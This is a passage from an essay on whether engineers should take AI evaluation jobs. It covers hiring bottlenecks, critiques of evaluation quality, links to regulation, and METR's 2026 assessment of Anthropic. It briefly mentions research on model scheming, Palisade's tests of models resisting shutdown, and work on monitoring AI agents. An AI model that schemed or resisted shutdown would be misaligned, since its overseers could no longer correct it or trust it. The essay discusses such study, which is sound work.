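Apollo Research has recently been hiring for more than evaluations. In August it advertised a security engineer job in London and San Francisco, partly to protect the trust of the AI companies whose unreleased models it tests. Around September it was looking for people to work on monitoring AI agents, with no formal background in AI safety required. It also sells a monitoring product called Watcher. An engineer may therefore find that an evaluation organization's open jobs are in security or product development, where earlier evaluation projects are less relevant.

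### Why employers short of staff turn beginners away

In that autumn announcement, Apollo said the main thing holding back its monitoring work was a lack of "hands on deck". In September 2026, Xander Davies, one of the leaders of AISI's misuse red team, also described hiring as the bottleneck. His team was open to junior applicants at the time but wanted people with hands-on experience of language-model research or development.

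MATS Research, which runs the MATS mentoring programme, offers the best explanation of how such a shortage can coexist with so few places for beginners. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, who described a lack of senior people able to supervise others. A senior person can mentor only a few junior colleagues before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations prefer recruits who need little guidance, even when they have money for more staff.

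Suppose a team has four senior researchers, each able to supervise two juniors. Once it has eight juniors, extra funding alone doesn't let it take on a ninth. Another senior researcher would add their own work and make room for two more juniors. The team could therefore badly need senior researchers and still reject every beginner who applied.

The employers MATS interviewed rely heavily on people they trust, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. They give more weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, than to credentials, interviews or publications. So working on a project alone helps a job-seeker less than doing the same work under an experienced reviewer. Newcomers who can no longer contribute code to Inspect Evals have lost a possible reference as well as the teaching.

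The skills in short supply are also hard to show in a small project. Employers wanted people who could navigate a large codebase, coordinate with other teams, and judge when code has to last and when a quick script will do. Above all, they wanted research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. METR's Evaluation Execution job is unusual in treating research taste as a bonus.

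AI tools are raising hiring standards further. The interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents because they notice poorly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone later has to rewrite it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. For now, technical teams prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, which is close to what Hobbhahn's guide teaches.

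MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important route into jobs. But the employers' adverts fit its account. Apollo offers no internships and wants people who can work without close oversight, and three of AISI's four October vacancies were for a senior engineer or a team lead. The main counterexample is the June advert for AISI's Core Technology team, which offered junior engineers a job and coaching.

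Senior people from other industries also find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) draws on accounts from 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other fields, who described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. Experienced engineers are better placed than most of that group because METR and AISI hire directly for skills they already have.

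Evaluation experience can also help people get jobs elsewhere. MATS found that AI companies usually fill production safety roles from their existing engineering staff, but for safety research roles they may consider outsiders with expertise in evaluating language models. People also move from AI companies into evaluation work. In its job adverts, AISI mentions colleagues who previously worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

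## The objection that evaluations draw people away from harder problems

Even an engineer who could get one of these jobs might do more good elsewhere. Critics have argued that many evaluations are too weak to be useful, that the work attracts people who could work on harder technical problems, and that it takes effort away from campaigning for regulation. These objections rest on different evidence, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

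### Easy to start, hard to do well

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised the problem of quality in July 2024. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worried that people were choosing evaluations mainly because something had to be done and this was something they could do. He judges a proposed evaluation on four criteria, and often sees proposals that fail all of them:

1. Researchers can measure the property rigorously, with a design simple enough for outsiders to see that nobody chose it to get a particular result.
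2. The results are informative across a wide range of ability. A test with a single pass mark says little except when models are close to it.
3. The capability clearly worries people, as hacking and deception do.
4. The result would prompt a useful response. If nobody knows what the response should be, Ngo thinks working that out is often more valuable than building the test.

A test could rigorously measure how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, and researchers could track the percentage over time. But few people outside the field would find the result alarming, and it isn't obvious what anyone should do if the figure is 30%.

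Ngo's third criterion led to a disagreement. He thought tests of whether AI can automate machine-learning research would worry only people who already feared a catastrophe. Daniel Eth replied that many people dismiss such fears because they sound like science fiction, and would reconsider once AI was doing the research. Later events support Eth's view. When METR published an estimate in November 2026 of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, AP (2026) reported it the same day. The subject now interests people other than specialists, though news coverage doesn't show that the public is alarmed.

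Ngo also expects a few evaluations to be far more valuable than the rest, as in most science, and worries that people miss this because evaluations are easy to start. Suppose that of 100 projects, 90 are worth one unit each, nine are worth ten and one is worth 200. The average is 3.8, but most are worth one. When a reader asked about grants, Ngo said he still favoured people doing this work and funders supporting talented people to do it, but wanted them to choose and design their projects better.

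Harry Mayne is more concerned with the damage a poor evaluation can do. His *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* responds to a UK AISI paper that criticised research on scheming and called for control conditions, clear definitions and less reliance on anecdotes. He sees evaluations as a way to decide where scarce researchers and grants should go. Researchers show that a threat is possible, then estimate how often it would arise in realistic use and how much harm it would do. Suppose a test finds apparent scheming in 20% of trials, but in three-quarters of those the model was only following an instruction in the prompt. The real rate is 5%, so anyone who relied on the 20% figure would overestimate the threat by a factor of four.

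Some researchers defend exaggerated demonstrations because they bring new people and money into the field. Mayne concedes that they probably bring in more than they misdirect. He still objects because exaggeration damages the field's credibility and poor measurements make it harder to tell whether a safety technique works. He also argues that the new people and money go to the threat in the demonstration and are slow to move elsewhere.

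An engineer can answer much of this criticism by doing fewer projects, using proper controls, and finding out beforehand who would use the results. This is harder without an experienced reviewer.

### Choosing problems because they are tractable

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most safety researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He doesn't name evaluations. He imagines a researcher, Alice, who spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when outside observations are misleading. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Another imaginary researcher, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. He gets modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

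This selection can change what a whole field works on without anyone deciding that Bob's problem is more important. If 100 people start on each kind of problem, and 80 stay with the easier one but only 10 with the harder one, 89% of those who remain are working on the easier problem. Wentworth thinks newcomers also flinch when they glimpse the central difficulty and see no way to begin, so they turn back to a simpler version and find a justification afterwards.

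Evaluations fit this pattern well. Dahlgren recommends benchmarking partly because any result is informative, so a researcher nearly always has something to show. Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's thread, used to think of evaluations as something people do when they aren't making progress on harder things. But Wentworth allows that the easy problems might be the right ones. He assumes that most of the field has chosen badly and refers readers elsewhere for that argument. His account explains how people could drift into evaluations, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to do so.

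Wentworth's views on recruitment weaken the objection for most engineers. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the degree, and he has found no substitute for years of technical study. If he is right, a typical software engineer who turns down evaluation work still won't be equipped for the problems he considers most important. The objection is stronger for someone with a deep background in mathematics or physics who prefers evaluations because results come sooner.

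Funders may also draw people toward evaluations. The forum post *What's the deal with evals* complains that funders seem especially keen on them. A commenter there suggests this is because a grant for an evaluation produces something concrete, while theoretical research may produce nothing and a policy campaign may change nothing. The commenter adds that AI companies use evaluations, so funding them helps funders stay on good terms with the companies. The commenter presents this as guesswork, and neither the post nor the comment has figures on grants.

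The post also gives engineers a more practical test, which is whether an AI company would build the evaluation anyway. If so, the engineer is doing the company's work for free. Another commenter, who had built eight evaluations without funding, added that the effect depends on the skill being evaluated. Training models to score well on the commenter's deception game would probably make AI more dangerous, but training them to resist disinformation could help.

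### Evaluations and regulation

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, which was online by March 2026, a ControlAI adviser opposes further investment in evaluations and thinks it plausible that existing work should stop. The adviser starts from Apollo's own account of how its work would help, which assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action on worrying results. The adviser says that no such regulations exist and that evaluations are taking effort away from passing them.

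Commenters replied that AI laws exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one believed evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. This only partly answers the adviser, who had complained about the lack of requirements for audits and for acting on the results. The commenters' closest example was the code of practice under the EU's Act, which calls for external evaluations of models with systemic risks, but signing it is voluntary.

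Other commenters replied more convincingly that legislators struggle to pass a rule nobody knows how to carry out, but if tests and trained evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make their use compulsory. Regulators already draw on this expertise; METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. On this view, evaluators and campaigners help each other. One commenter warned, however, that an evaluator who tells a non-specialist that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe might make that person complacent, even if the statement is true.

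The adviser also argues that evaluators leave the public to prove a model dangerous, when companies ought to prove that their research is safe. A commenter replied that in common-law countries the public already has the burden of proof, because an activity is legal until lawmakers restrict it. American drug companies did not have to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules.

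METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to what the adviser wants. The company carries the burden of proof, although it does so voluntarily. It sets out its case that the risks are low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey the company had relied on.

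The adviser's last argument is that evaluators depend on AI companies, which decide when and on what terms they can access models. Insiders told the adviser that public criticism would lose them that access. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR criticised Anthropic in May and by August was working inside the company. But in September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

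Close ties can also hurt the campaign for regulation. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points to Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's SB 1047 while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had arguably already lost the bill a lot of support.

### Company decisions in 2026

The adviser believed that no outside evaluation had ever led a company to block, postpone or constrain a model before release. Some releases did slow down later in 2026. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). This was a constraint before general release, but it came from a government with security concerns, and it doesn't show that an outside evaluator's findings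 prompted the request.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic is a better test of the claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or three times.

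Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says in the report that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted.

The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing Anthropic made for its planned share sale. Together with METR's dates and the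 later delay, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 29 October | METR's team finishes its work at Anthropic |
| 2 November | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and review |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |
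| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay to its latest frontier model |

This order doesn't establish that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold three days before METR published, but METR's team had finished its work there by then, so the company may already have known the findings. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Meeting the threshold didn't oblige it to stop development. Zinner explains that the policy sets out plans for closer internal monitoring, security research and alignment assessments, but that Anthropic doesn't commit to following its stricter recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

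The reasons for the delay are also open to interpretation. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic wanted to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, gives his broader reason that safety and security had to keep up with the pace of development. METR had just measured that pace, and its figures may have influenced him, but Anthropic announced the delay as its own decision. A release plan that Anthropic changed after seeing METR's figures would be stronger evidence of METR's influence.

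None of these cases shows an outside evaluation forcing a company to hold back a model, so they don't contradict the adviser's narrow claim. The work may still have other effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's report had led many people to expect faster progress, and he backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. The adviser acknowledges that ControlAI itself sometimes uses test results, such as Palisade's on whether models resist shutdown, though it relies more on explicit warnings from leading experts.

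### How much of the field works on evaluations

Evaluations crowd out other work only if they take people, money or attention that would otherwise have gone to it. Their share of the field indicates how large this effect could be, though it can't prove that the effect exists. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. It lists evaluations as a separate category, with 50 people at AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo. Together, these 100 people made up about 17% of the technical total.

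McAleese's other entries add up to 122 people in interpretability and 79 at advocacy organisations. Only 12 worked at active organisations in theoretical research or agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. There were somewhat more evaluators than advocates, and about eight times as many evaluators as these theorists. The small number of theorists is consistent with Wentworth's account of a field that favours tractable problems, although he doesn't think theory is the only hard work worth doing.

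McAleese gives each technical organisation a single category, so evaluators inside AI companies appear under other headings. For example, he puts all 40 people he counts at Anthropic under interpretability. If half of the 85 technical staff he lists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked on evaluations, the share working on evaluations would rise to about 24%. The figures are also rough, because McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

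McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. He dates all three evaluators to 2023, so the technical workforce doubled and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold over the period in which they appeared. That is some evidence against the idea that evaluations drew people away from policy work. It isn't conclusive, because he included more organisations in the later count and policy work might have grown even faster without evaluators. His growth curves also can't show whether evaluations displaced other technical research, because they give each organisation its 2025 staffing for every year since its founding.

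He leaves out funding, where crowding out is more plausible because a funder can move a grant from theory to evaluations far more easily than an engineer can move from cloud systems to theoretical mathematics. Grantmakers could test this by publishing several years of spending by type of work, along with the proposals they rejected.

### What an engineer would otherwise have done

How much other safety work loses depends on what entrants would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 engineers join evaluation organisations. If 70 would have stayed in ordinary software jobs, 20 would have joined other technical safety teams and ten would have campaigned for regulation, other safety work loses 30 people rather than 100. Tracking applicants whom METR, Apollo and AISI narrowly rejected would be more informative than surveying entrants, who may not know what they would have done. The objection would be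 much stronger if most of those applicants went into advocacy or other safety research than if most kept their software jobs.

The job adverts from METR and AISI suggest that evaluations draw fairly few engineers away from harder safety problems, because both organizations recruit people whose main experience is in building software. A senior researcher who joins an evaluation organization, however, can no longer supervise people on another safety team.

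A field can have too many evaluators even when a particular engineer is right to become one. On McAleese's figures, one more person would increase the staff of the three evaluation organizations by 1%, and that engineer might be far better at building agent tests than at persuading legislators. It's also possible that the field needs more good evaluations but a particular engineer should do something else, because they can't get a job or competent supervision. The adviser's preferred alternative is explaining extinction risk to lawmakers and the public, and an engineer who is good at that could reasonably choose it without believing that evaluators do harm.
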